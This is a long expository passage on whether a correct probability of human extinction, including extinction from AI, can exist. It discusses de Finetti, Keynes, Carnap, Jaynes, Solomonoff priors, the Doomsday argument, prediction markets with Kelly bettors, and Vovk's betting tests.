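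Savage answered Aumann by describing the consequences more fully, so that the prize becomes "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that Savage's theory then requires preferences about impossible arrangements, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) similarly objects that it makes no sense to assume the same consequences are possible in every outcome when one outcome is death. It instead considers hypothetical choices of the probabilities themselves, which is close to what the genie offers.

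A drawback of this solution is that nobody will ever meet the genie. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to state-dependent utility has to rely on preferences that go beyond actual choices. Betting was attractive partly because it showed which beliefs a person was ready to act on. The wheel shows only what she says she would do, so using it is closer to asking for her opinion in a disciplined way.

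Her answer also changes if her own later actions can affect the outcome. Baccelli gives the example of an archer offered a bet that pays $100 if he misses a target. Even an excellent shot may accept, because he can miss on purpose. Similarly, a head of government might put the risk of extinction at 10% if she does nothing and at 4% if she negotiates a treaty. If she intends to negotiate, she should refuse a wheel with a 6% chance of doom. A private citizen who expects no treaty should accept it, even if the two agree about everything else, including what a treaty would achieve. The wheel therefore measures a credence that takes the chooser's own plans into account. Ord's one in six likewise depends on the efforts he expects people to make.

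Some people may also dislike the act of spinning the wheel. Someone who spun it and lost would be responsible for everyone's death, so she might refuse to spin at a 5% risk even though she put the risk on the present course at 10%. One check is to reverse the default, so that the wheel spins unless she stops it. Suppose she would stop it only if its chance of causing extinction were above 15%. If she is equally reluctant to interfere in both cases, her credence is 10%, halfway between 5% and 15%. This check doesn't help if she objects to leaving humanity's fate to a wheel, because that objection makes her favor the present course both times.

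### Coherent at 1% and at 90%

If coherence is the only test, people can still make mistakes about extinction. Someone who gives 10% to human extinction from AI this century but only 5% to human extinction from any cause in the same period has contradicted herself. But two people who have seen the same evidence can give extinction probabilities of 1% and 90%, and by this test neither is mistaken, as long as the first gives survival 99% and the second gives it 10%.

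New evidence may not bring them together quickly either. Suppose both learn of evidence they agree is ten times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not. Updating by Bayes' rule, the first person moves from 1% to about 9%, and the second from 90% to about 99%. To reach the 90% at which the second began, the first would need evidence 891 times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not.

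De Finetti accepted this consequence. In the preface to his 1974 book on probability, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. The fullest philosophical statement of his reasons is a 1931 essay, published in English as *Probabilism* (de Finetti, 1989). He held that whatever probability someone gives to an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". If someone gives rain a 30% probability and it rains, the rain doesn't refute her, because she never said it would stay dry.

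De Finetti denied that observed frequencies can refute a person's degree of belief. A thousand coin tosses with about 500 heads seem to confirm that the probability of heads was one half, but he argued that they produce just one of 2^1000 possible sequences, and that seeing one sequence doesn't show that all were equally probable. The law of large numbers implies only that the frequency will very probably be close to the probability, so anyone who uses it to give probability an objective meaning is already relying on the concept of probability.

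De Finetti also rejected the idea that people with the same information should agree. A rule that they give equal probabilities to cases that differ in no relevant way still requires someone to decide which differences are relevant, and he argued that this decision is already a judgement of probability. For example, a superstitious person may think that eclipses cause wars. Someone who denies this, he argued, is only saying that seeing an eclipse would not make them expect a war. The same argument applies to the disputed choice of a reference class for AI.

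De Finetti applied the same reasoning to a lottery. A numerologist who gives a 90% probability to the number 7 coming up and 80% to 39 is coherent as long as he gives at least 70% to both coming up, since 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. De Finetti agreed that such a person seems crazy, but compared this reaction to his horror at someone who thinks castor oil is the most delicious drink in the world. He saw wide agreement about lotteries as a coincidence of opinions, not evidence of a hidden truth.

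Most critics' main objection to the view is that if the numerologist has made no mistake, neither has someone who gives extinction a 90% probability because of a dream. Berkovitz quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that de Finetti's approach permits beliefs "we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz thinks the complaint confuses what a probability is with how people should arrive at one. In his reading, de Finetti wanted people to reason rigorously from all the available information, even though the final judgement is their own.

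That would rule out the dreamer, but it does much less to settle the dispute about AI, where people on both sides have studied the subject for years. De Finetti could ask them to examine their reasons again, but if they did so carefully and still gave 1% and 90%, he would have no grounds for calling either number wrong.

Vovk (2023) states in *Logic of subjective probability* that coherence alone does not connect forecasts with reality. He proposes to test a forecaster by betting imaginary money against her at her own odds. The more the money grows, the stronger the evidence against her, and on the scale he uses a hundredfold gain is decisive. Against a 90% forecast of extinction by 2100, a sceptic could bet $1 on survival and have $10 if people were still alive, which falls between "substantial" and "strong" evidence. Against a 1% forecast, the same bet would return only $1.01. A $1 bet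 on extinction against the 1% forecast would return $100 if extinction occurred, but nobody would be alive to observe the result.

De Finetti might not have allowed a probability of extinction at all. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Nobody could verify that humanity had gone extinct, although people alive in 2100 could verify that it had survived until then.

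## The view that the evidence fixes the right probability

If two people with the same evidence give extinction probabilities of 1% and 90%, de Finetti has no grounds for calling either wrong. Other philosophers and statisticians think at least one of them must be wrong, because the evidence fixes a single right number, the evidential probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave the classic statement of this view. He compared probability to distance, since a claim is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a town is distant only from some starting point. What a person knows depends on her circumstances, but Keynes held that the probability relative to that knowledge "has been fixed objectively, and is independent of our opinion".

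The comparison explains how a probability can change without anyone having made a mistake. A traveller's arrival in the town doesn't change the fact that she was three miles away when she set out. Similarly, NASA's 3.1% probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth can have been right on the evidence of 18 February 2025, even though 0.004% was right on later evidence.

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey summed up Keynes's claim as saying that if another man in similar circumstances had a different degree of belief, he would be wrong. Ramsey doubted that the relations Keynes described between evidence and conclusion exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said he could not perceive them and pointed out that people who thought they could perceive them disagreed about them. Keynes conceded that nobody could prove his view or define the relation in simpler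 terms. Anyone who wants to correct the person at 90% therefore needs a way to work out the right number.

### Carnap, Jaynes and Williamson

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate the right probability from the structure of a language. Suppose there are three balls, and the language can describe each one only as red or not red. That allows eight complete descriptions of the balls. Carnap grouped them by how many balls are red (none, one, two or three), gave each group a probability of 1/4, and divided that equally among the descriptions in the group. Before anyone looks, the third ball has a probability of 1/2 of being red. If the first ball turns out to be red, the rule raises this to 2/3. A person who follows the rule learns from experience, and two people who follow it with the same evidence will agree.

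But infinitely many other rules allow learning, and Carnap later accepted a whole family of them. Suppose each observed thing belongs to one of k types, and s_j of the s things observed so far were of type j. The probability that the next one is of type j is then (s_j + λ/k)/(s + λ), where a larger λ means slower learning. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. If each year counts as one trial with two possible results, survival and extinction, then λ = 2 gives extinction next year a probability of 1/83, or 1.2%, and λ = 20 gives 10/101, or 9.9%. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either value. The answers also depend on which properties the language has words for, and scientists keep changing their vocabulary.

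The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that consistency requires two people with the same relevant information to start from the same prior. His method was to choose the most evenly spread set of probabilities that agrees with the information, meaning the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p. If the information is only a list of options, this makes all of them equally probable.

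The method works only with information that Jaynes called testable, meaning that there is a procedure for deciding whether a proposed set of probabilities agrees with it. "There is at least a 90% probability that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that it might exceed 100" is not, even if Jones is an excellent judge. Jaynes accepted that such a remark is information, but knew of no way to put it into the mathematics. Much of what people know about engineered pandemics or advanced AI seems untestable in the same way.

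Spreading probability evenly also requires a decision about what to spread it over. Suppose someone knows nothing about the risk of extinction per century and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her probability of extinction this century is 50%. If she instead treats every value of the *yearly* risk as equally likely, and assumes that this risk stays constant, her probability of surviving 100 years is 1/101, so extinction gets 99%. Jaynes knew about this problem and proposed finding the changes of description that leave a problem essentially the same, then requiring a prior that doesn't change with them. This gives a unique prior in some problems in physics and statistics, and he claimed objectivity only for "a certain class of problems". It is hard to see which symmetry would settle whether to spread probability evenly over the yearly risk of extinction or the risk per century.

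Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that evidential probability is objective but does not seek a formula for it. He supposes that every hypothesis has some plausibility of its own before anyone investigates it, which he represents with a probability distribution P. The evidential probability of a hypothesis h is then P(h | e), where e is the person's evidence, which Williamson identifies with everything she knows. On this account, everyone can be certain of a hypothesis despite strong evidence against it. Williamson declines to say how anyone could measure P, because he thinks people can often theorize usefully with a vague notion before they can define it.

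Criminal investigations make this view attractive because there seems to be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to each suspect, even though detectives have no formula for it. But the example supports less than Keynes claimed. It shows that some degrees of belief fit the evidence badly, which is enough to fault the numerologist who is 90% sure of his lottery number, but not that exactly one degree fits. The evidence about extinction might rule out both one in a billion and 99% without settling whether the right probability is 3% or 8%.

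### Solomonoff's simplicity prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a far more general formula in 1964. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) sets out the formula before criticising it. Solomonoff represents all observations as one long string of zeros and ones and treats computer programs as hypotheses about how the string continues. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The prior for a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it, leaving out any program that only adds unread bits to another.

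To get a probability of extinction, an ideal reasoner would take all the programs that reproduce everything observed so far. She would add up the weights of those whose output goes on to include extinction, and divide by the total weight of all the programs she took. The raw weights don't quite obey the rules of probability, but mathematicians can rescale them so that they do. Nobody has to choose a list of hypotheses, because every pattern that a computer could produce is included.

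Somebody has to choose the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But one can design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a reasoner who used it would expect a one after ten zeros. Neth sees no principled reason to prefer the "natural" language. The choice has a limited effect, because programs in one language will run in another if a translator comes first, so the weights differ by at most a fixed factor. But that factor can be enormous. A 100-bit translator allows a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

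Rathmanner and Hutter accept in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that for any short string and any continuation, someone can pick a language that predicts that continuation. They propose to reduce this dependence on language by first feeding in existing knowledge, at the extreme all of science, because the choice of language matters less as the string grows. If the added knowledge bears on extinction, the evidence may fix the probability after all. But a billion bits of data on star positions would do little to help choose between two programs that differ only in what they predict after people build a superintelligent AI.

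### The hope that priors wash out

The remedy relies on an old hope that people who start with different priors will end up agreeing if they see enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state it for two people who watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Let P and Q be their probabilities. The theorem has two conditions:

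- P and Q are both countably additive, so that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.
- Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so that any event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q.

Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks towards zero as the observations accumulate.

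Pomatto and colleagues show that both conditions matter. Without countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected, two people can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever. They also show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. For example, someone who gives a mechanism of extinction a probability of exactly zero will never come to believe in it, whatever evidence she sees.

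The eventual agreement is broad enough to cover even claims that no finite set of observations could verify, such as "all ravens are black", an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But the theorem doesn't limit how long agreement takes. Two people can satisfy both conditions and still assign very different probabilities in 2099 to human extinction by 2100, when the question will be settled anyway.

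Solomonoff priors based on different languages satisfy the conditions, so ideal reasoners who use them will almost surely come to agree. But nobody can be such a reasoner, because no program can calculate a Solomonoff prior. Defenders of these priors reply that programs can approximate them. Neth argues that the defenders can't appeal to both agreement and approximation, because the approximations need not come to agree. He uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a string that always does the opposite of whatever the predictor gives the higher probability. The predictor never comes to predict this string correctly, and must give the whole infinite string a probability of zero. A second predictor may give the same string a positive probability, and then absolute continuity fails. By a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart,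 at least one of the two must then give a positive probability to their disagreeing maximally in the end, even though they share the same evidence. Any estimate of the probability of extinction that people could actually compute is open to this problem.

### Agreement near certainty and agreement in the middle

Even when people's probabilities converge, arithmetic limits the values they can converge on. Suppose one person gives extinction a prior of 5% and another gives it 60%. Both learn of evidence that they agree is twice as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) by this ratio.

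| Shared likelihood ratio | First person | Second person | Ratio between their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 60% | 28.5 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 75% | 28.5 |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.9% | 28.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.005% | 0.15% | 28.5 |

The ratio between their odds never changes, because both odds are multiplied by the same number. Moderately strong evidence increases the gap between their probabilities, from 55 percentage points to about 65 in the second row. Their probabilities come close only when the evidence is strong enough to leave both of them nearly certain, one way or the other, so they can't both arrive at 30%.

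Shared evidence does bring together opinions about an unknown *rate*. Suppose the same two people disagree about how often a new type of valve fails. The first expects 5% of valves to fail and the second expects 60%, and each is about as confident as if she had already seen 20 valves tested. They then test 1,000 valves, and 300 fail. The first now expects a failure rate of (1 + 300)/(20 + 1,000), or 29.5%, and the second expects (12 + 300)/(20 + 1,000), or 30.6%. Their estimates are now close because every test is evidence about the rate, and a rate can be 30%, but no such series of tests is possible for extinction.

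People can still agree on a middling probability for a single event if they agree on how it would come about. Suppose our two people accept that extinction has a probability of 70% if one theory of AI is true and 2% if its rival is. The first person gives the dangerous theory a probability of about 4.4% and the second gives it about 85%, so their estimates of extinction are 5% and 60%. Both will move to 70% if evidence then establishes the dangerous theory, or to 2% if it establishes the safe one. This doesn't contradict the table, because they no longer share a likelihood ratio for extinction and agree only on how likely extinction is under each theory. To reach the same estimate, they need evidence that separates the theories.

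### The argument that some catastrophes have no canonical probability

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that present evidence cannot fix the right probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. On this view, the probability of an asteroid impact is canonical, but the probability of doom from AI is not. The essay argues that reasoners would disagree about such catastrophes even with unlimited computing power and Solomonoff priors.

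The author first treats a framework as a programming language, which makes some stories about the future short and others long. One example, based on Yudkowsky, is a language in which a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals is simple to express. The other is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In that language, the short story is perhaps the one in which institutions keep AI safe. (The author does not claim to speak for either man.) In a numerical example, the first language favors the dangerous theories by ten bits, or 1,024 to 1, and the second favors the safe theories by the same amount. If extinction has a probability of 70% on the dangerous theories and 2% on the safe ones, its total probability is 69.9% in the first language and 2.1% in the second. Adding moderate theories may not help,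 because a change of language can re-weight whole groups of theories at once. If both groups predict everything seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and neither total changes.

New evidence could even widen the gap between the totals. The author imagines that a company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. In the first framework, this shows that AI is outrunning human control, so the risk rises. In the second, it is a warning that will prompt governments to act, so the risk falls. If the person at 60% doubles her odds and the person at 5% halves hers, they move to 75% and 2.6%. The author expects a mixture of such readings to make the gap fluctuate rather than close.

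The last step is that no finite record can establish that the event itself, a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, has happened, because humanity might recover later. The author concludes that any program that sorts simulated futures into doomed and safe ones in finite time will misclassify some. Reducing these errors requires adding detail to the definition that neither data nor computation can supply, so people with different frameworks may add different details.

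Parts of this argument are proved. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves every prior unchanged, and if two languages reverse the weights in this way, the gap between the totals follows by arithmetic. The gap is bounded, because the length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how much the weights can differ. No procedure that stops after a finite record can correctly classify every infinite future by what happens after the record ends.

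Other parts of the argument are assumptions. The most important is that the rival theories fit the evidence so far equally well, which is a claim about AI rather than a theorem. The zero-day case is invented, and the wandering gap comes from a model that assumes a certain share of observations will push the frameworks apart. The ideal reasoners in the essay will almost surely agree if observations continue without end. As Neth explains, Solomonoff priors in different languages give zero probability to the same events, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Permanent division would require one side to rule out completely something that the other thinks possible. The argument is therefore better read as one about delayed agreement, which is still a serious problem because a government can't wait for an endless series of observations.

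The step about permanence also assumes that a person needs a sorting program to have a probability. She needs one if she estimates the risk by running simulations and counting, but she can have a probability for a claim that no finite record can verify, as the example of the ravens shows. The difficulty is also much smaller for human extinction by a stated date than for existential catastrophe, because a finite record can show whether anyone is alive on 31 December 2100.

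### Would everyday evidence be enough?

The commenter who raised the case of the aliens and the approaching object disputed the assumption that the theories fit equally well, because we can already test the models behind them against everyday knowledge. An ideal reasoner could test them much further by simulating a million civilizations atom by atom as they built superintelligent AI, and counting how many survived.

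The author answered that this confuses unlimited computing power with unlimited evidence. If two theories fit the same record exactly, more calculation will only work out the prior more precisely. An ideal reasoner also doesn't know the true laws of the universe, so it has to weigh every set of laws that fits the observations. Even a reasoner that knew the future position of every atom would have to decide whether that arrangement counted as doom.

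The last point again applies mainly to existential catastrophe, since we can fairly easily tell whether an arrangement of atoms contains living people. The rest of the answer would count equally against a canonical probability of an asteroid impact. A theory in which gravity stops working the day before the asteroid arrives also fits every observation made so far. Astronomers ignore it because it is needlessly complicated in any language they would consider using, and they still treat the probability of impact as canonical. Since rival theories fit the record exactly in both cases, the difference between AI and asteroids must be that reasonable people share a ranking of simplicity for theories of gravity but not for theories of how AI will turn out.

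The commenter has a good reason to think that this difference would disappear for an ideal reasoner. Rival views about AI are rough summaries of what machines and institutions would do, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could derive much of that from physical laws that both sides already accept. She would still be uncertain about the starting conditions, but she would have little need for either view. This supports the idea of a correct evidential probability better than it supports anyone's estimate, because people can't do that derivation and have to rely on the rough summaries.

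### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is a much shorter route to a probability. It uses almost no evidence about particular dangers and starts only from roughly how many humans have lived so far. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print. Bostrom gives a worked example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on this kind of reasoning. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. On ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on, someone gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. About 60 billion people came before her. If she reasons as though she were a random draw from all humans who will ever live, her probability of having her place in the order is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The likelihood ratio is 1,000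 in favour of the smaller total, so her 5% becomes about 98%, as in the table above.

The doomsday argument compares people to numbered balls drawn from an urn. If an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million, and someone draws number 7, she should be almost certain that it holds ten. The comparison is disputed, and Bostrom himself thinks the argument ultimately fails.

Even if the Doomsday argument succeeds, it gives only a likelihood ratio. Someone whose prior probability of doom is 0.01% instead of 5% ends at about 9%. The physicist Richard Gott tried to do without priors. He assumed that an observer arrives at a random point in the lifetime of whatever she is observing, which gives a 95% probability that its remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For humanity, this means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births. Bostrom objects that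 observers shouldn't ignore the other things they know. A terrorist outside Stonehenge with a truck full of explosives has better evidence about the monument's future than its age. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that believers in the argument must get their prior the same way as everyone else, by assessing the actual threats.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, replaces this assessment with a general rule. He treats Earth as one of many planets with observers, assumes that their populations follow a pattern common among cities and microbes, and adds a standard prior for the smallest population size. Under these assumptions, if r people have lived so far, the probability that humanity ends before another B are born is B/(B + r). He takes r to be about 100 billion and assumes 140 million births a year. That adds nearly 12 billion people from 2016 to 2100,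 so the formula gives about 11%. After allowing for r to be three times larger or smaller, he arrives at 13% by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year. His count includes any later observers on Earth, whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*, so this is not quite the probability of human extinction.

The figure changes with the class of observers. About 10 billion people have been born since the first nuclear weapons, and if they are the relevant class, the same formula gives 54% instead of 11%. Simpson would reject this choice. He says that people can always find a recent landmark, and that picking one because it is recent biases the result. He thinks different classes are harmless if people choose them without this bias, because each gives a reasonable estimate of its own size. But the chosen class then determines whose end the estimate is about, so people still face the reference class problem when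 they decide which end matters.

Bostrom describes a case in which a wider class removes the effect. Suppose we knew that the universe contained a million civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion. A random person would be 1,000 times as likely to belong to any particular large civilization as to any particular small one, so belonging to humanity makes it much more probable that humanity is one of the large ones. A person's early place within humanity then makes this less probable by the same factor, and the estimate returns to the original 5%. The two effects cancel only if we know the proportions, so merely suspecting that aliens exist would not be enough.

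The result depends on what the reference class counts as well as on which members it includes. Simpson notes that if medicine extended lives almost indefinitely, births could fall so low that even a small number of future people would span a very long time. Because the argument limits the number of future people, it would then allow humanity a very long future. If the class consists of moments of experience instead, longer lives count toward the limit just as additional births do, so extending lives would no longer allow humanity a longer future.

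## The price in an ideal prediction market as the correct estimate

Formulas for the correct probability of extinction require someone to choose a prior, a programming language or a reference class. An ideal market would leave those choices to competing traders. Under this proposal, the correct probability of a claim at a given date is the price at which a share that pays $1 if the claim is true would trade in an ideal market whose traders had the evidence available then. If a share in human extinction by 2100 would trade at 8 cents today, the correct estimate today is 8%, even if forecasters disagree and no one ever runs such a market.

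### Peirce and the end of inquiry

The proposal resembles the American philosopher Charles Peirce's definition of truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Peirce gave the example of scientists measuring the speed of light by different methods. Their results may differ at first, but they move towards a single value as each method improves. Peirce accepted that human stubbornness could delay agreement for as long as humanity lasts, but he thought that if another species took up the inquiry after humans died out, it would still have to reach the same opinion eventually.

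Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth would presumably be busy keeping warm and finding food, so his opinions might be no wiser than ours. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, replies that Peirce used "the end of inquiry" to mean its aim, not its final day. She compares this ideal to the frictionless plane, which doesn't exist but helped physicists state the laws of motion. A defender of the ideal market can make the same comparison.

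But Peirce's inquirers keep collecting evidence. Eventually they would find out whether humans had died out by 2100, and their final opinion would be yes or no rather than a probability such as 8%. To get a probability, the market proposal has to limit the evidence to what is available today and let only the reasoning and trading continue. Estimates of the speed of light converged because people kept making better measurements, so limiting the evidence removes much of Peirce's reason to expect agreement.

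### What an ideal market leaves out

Prices in real prediction markets depend on how long traders must wait for payment, what they know, how many of them there are, how much money they have and how they feel about risk. An ideal market has to remove the distortions these factors cause.

Delayed settlement can distort prices because traders can't use their money elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 5% probability of happening within ten years, but shares in it cost 20 cents. A trader who bets against the event pays 80 cents for a 95% chance of $1, an expected gain of about 19%. A bank that pays 4% a year would give her 48% over the same period with no risk, so she has no reason to correct the price. By 2100, the same bank would turn $1 into about $18, so even a trader who was certain of survival would bet against extinction by that date only if shares in it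 cost more than 94 cents.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this kind of distortion in a large set of real transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before settlement, but for more distant events they were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Newer data from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket show the same pattern. Under one correction in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before settlement corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Both companies have started to pay interest on open positions, and an ideal market would pay enough to offset the cost of tying up money until settlement.

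Information is harder to idealise. Each trader in a real market knows only part of the evidence, and the price may reflect some of it poorly or not at all. Economists have proved that a price can reflect everything the traders know, but Manski (2004) points out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that these proofs assume traders who start with the same prior, see different data, update by Bayes' rule and know all this about one another. The price in such a market is the probability that the shared prior gives on the combined evidence. The proofs can't settle a dispute about priors, because they assume that the traders already agree on the prior.

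Trading can also stop if the traders are too rational. Traders who know that the others are rational should assume that the market price reflects at least as much information as their own opinions. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) notes that they should then adopt the price as their belief, which leaves them no reason to bet. An ideal market therefore needs traders who keep some confidence in their own opinions when others disagree.

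The number of traders matters because in a small market one person's purchases can move the price, and she may buy less to avoid paying more. Most models assume that every trader is too small to affect the price. A larger market is also more likely to include someone with a good theory, though her money may be a tiny part of the total.

### Price and average belief

When traders disagree, the price depends on their money and their attitudes to risk as well as their opinions. Manski considers traders who care only about expected profit and whose budgets are unrelated to their opinions. Each trader bets her whole budget on the event if she thinks it more likely than the price implies, and against it if she thinks it less likely.

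Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each and the price is 75 cents. There must be equal numbers of shares for and against the event, because each pair pays out $1 in total. This happens if 75 traders spend $75 on 100 shares for the event, at 75 cents each, and 25 traders spend $25 on 100 shares against it, at 25 cents each. A price of 75 cents therefore means that 75% of the traders put the probability above 75%, but it doesn't show how far above.

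Manski applies this to a real contract, which paid $1 if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003 and cost 75 cents in October 2002. If three-quarters of the traders put the probability just above 75% and the rest put it at zero, their average belief was about 56%. If three-quarters were certain he would fall and the rest put the probability just below 75%, the average was about 94%. In general, a price of π is consistent with any average belief between π² and 2π − π². An extinction price of 10 cents could therefore come from an average belief anywhere from 1% to 19%. The result is the same if traders revise their opinions by moving part of the way towards the price.

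Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replies that Manski's argument does not challenge the claim made for prediction markets, which was that the price predicts events well, perhaps better than anything else. Nobody had claimed that the price was the traders' average belief. This is a good defence of election markets, because people can compare their prices with many results. There are no such results for extinction, so a defender needs another reason to trust how the market combines opinions.

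*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that Manski's traders are an extreme case. If traders have logarithmic utility, so that doubling their money is worth the same to them however much they have, and their wealth is unrelated to their opinions, the price equals the average belief. More cautious traders tend to push the price towards 0 or 100%, and bolder ones towards 50%. In most of the paper's calculations with moderately spread opinions, the price was within about one percentage point of the average belief. The gap was larger when opinions were more spread out or the price was close to 0 or 100%. Both conditions are common for extinction, since published estimates vary enormously and many are only a few per cent.

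### A market of Kelly bettors

Assuming logarithmic utility also gives the clearest account of how a market could improve on its traders. A trader with this utility bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If her credence p is above the price m, she stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event. If p is below m, she stakes a fraction (m − p)/m against it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that when all traders bet this way, supply equals demand when the price is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth.

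Suppose Ann and Ben have $50 each and are betting on whether a volcano will erupt this year. Ann's credence is 10% and Ben's is 60%, so the price is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%.

| Trader | Credence | Stake | Wealth after "no" | Wealth after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | $35.71 against | $69.23 | $14.29 |
| Ben | 60% | $19.23 for | $30.77 | $85.71 |

If the volcano stays quiet, Ann has about 69% of the money and Ben has 31%. If they bet on the same question next year with the same beliefs, the price will be 0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 60%, or about 25%. That is ten percentage points lower than before, although neither trader has changed their mind.

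Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer thinks that either Ann's probability or Ben's is correct, and gives each a prior of 50%. A quiet year has a probability of 90% if Ann is right and 40% if Ben is. After a quiet year, the observer's probability that Ann is right is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's share of the wealth always changes this way, so it works like the probability that the trader is right.

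Beygelzimer and colleagues tested this process in a simulation. They gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and random fixed opinions about an event that had a 50% chance of happening in each round. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the frequency observed so far. After 15 rounds, in which the event had occurred 10 times, the richest bettors were those with credences near two-thirds.

They also prove a limit on how much worse the market can do than its best trader. The limit uses the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln p when she gave probability p to what happened. Over any series of questions, the market's total penalty is at most any given trader's penalty plus ln(1/w), where w is her initial share of the money. To see why, suppose the market's penalty exceeds hers by D. Her share of the money has then grown from w to w × e^D. Her share can't exceed 1, so D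 can't exceed ln(1/w).

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the market do badly. With a million equally rich traders, the extra penalty is at most 13.8. Spread over 10,000 questions, that is at most 0.0014 per question, which is negligible. But on a single question, it allows the market to give a probability of one in a million to something that its best trader was certain would happen, so the guarantee barely constrains a market that settles only one question.

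Many real gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends, because they dislike its large swings or doubt their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the price then weights each trader's opinion by their wealth multiplied by that fraction. If Ben stakes half the Kelly amount because he is less confident, and Ann stakes all of it, the opening price is about 27% instead of 35%, even though the evidence is the same. An ideal market would therefore need a rule for how confident its traders should be, as well as one for how much wealth each should have.

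### Vovk's Forecaster and Sceptic

Vovk's imaginary bets against a forecaster offer another route to objectivity, without averaging anyone's opinions. Two players, Forecaster and Sceptic, play a game of many rounds. Sceptic starts with $1 and may never risk losing more than she has. If the outcomes follow Forecaster's probabilities, the chance that Sceptic ever turns her $1 into $100 is at most 1%, whatever strategy she uses. Vovk therefore has good reason to treat such a gain as decisive evidence against Forecaster's probabilities.

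Forecaster can be a published rule instead of a person. For example, the theory of how people inherit red-green colour-blindness gives a son a one-half probability of being colour-blind, and a daughter a probability of zero, if the father is unaffected and the mother carries the gene. Anyone can look up the rule and get the same answer. Vovk calls such probabilities impersonal. He argues that they approach objective probabilities when the rule and the conditions for applying it are clear, and when people have seriously tried to win money by betting against it and failed.

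Vovk shows that, over a long enough series of questions, two rules can't both pass every test while giving very different probabilities. If they could, this account would be in trouble. Suppose that Ann and Ben keep forecasting eruptions at 10% and 60%, and Sceptic starts with $1 to bet against each of them. One strategy multiplies the geometric mean of her two fortunes by 1/(√(0.1 × 0.6) + √(0.9 × 0.4)), or about 1.18, in every round. After 28 rounds, she must have more than $100 from betting against at least one of them, however often the volcano erupts. After one round, the strategy guarantees a geometric mean of only $1.18, which is barely evidence against either forecaster.

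Vovk doubts that the probabilities of individuals or groups can ever be objective. He knows of no example that fits the word without stretching its meaning, because the quality of human predictions can drop suddenly for many reasons. This doubt applies to real markets, whose prices come from a changing group of people. An ideal market might avoid it if someone wrote down every trader's strategy and starting money, since a public rule would then set the price. A logical inductor is such a rule for pricing shares in logical sentences.

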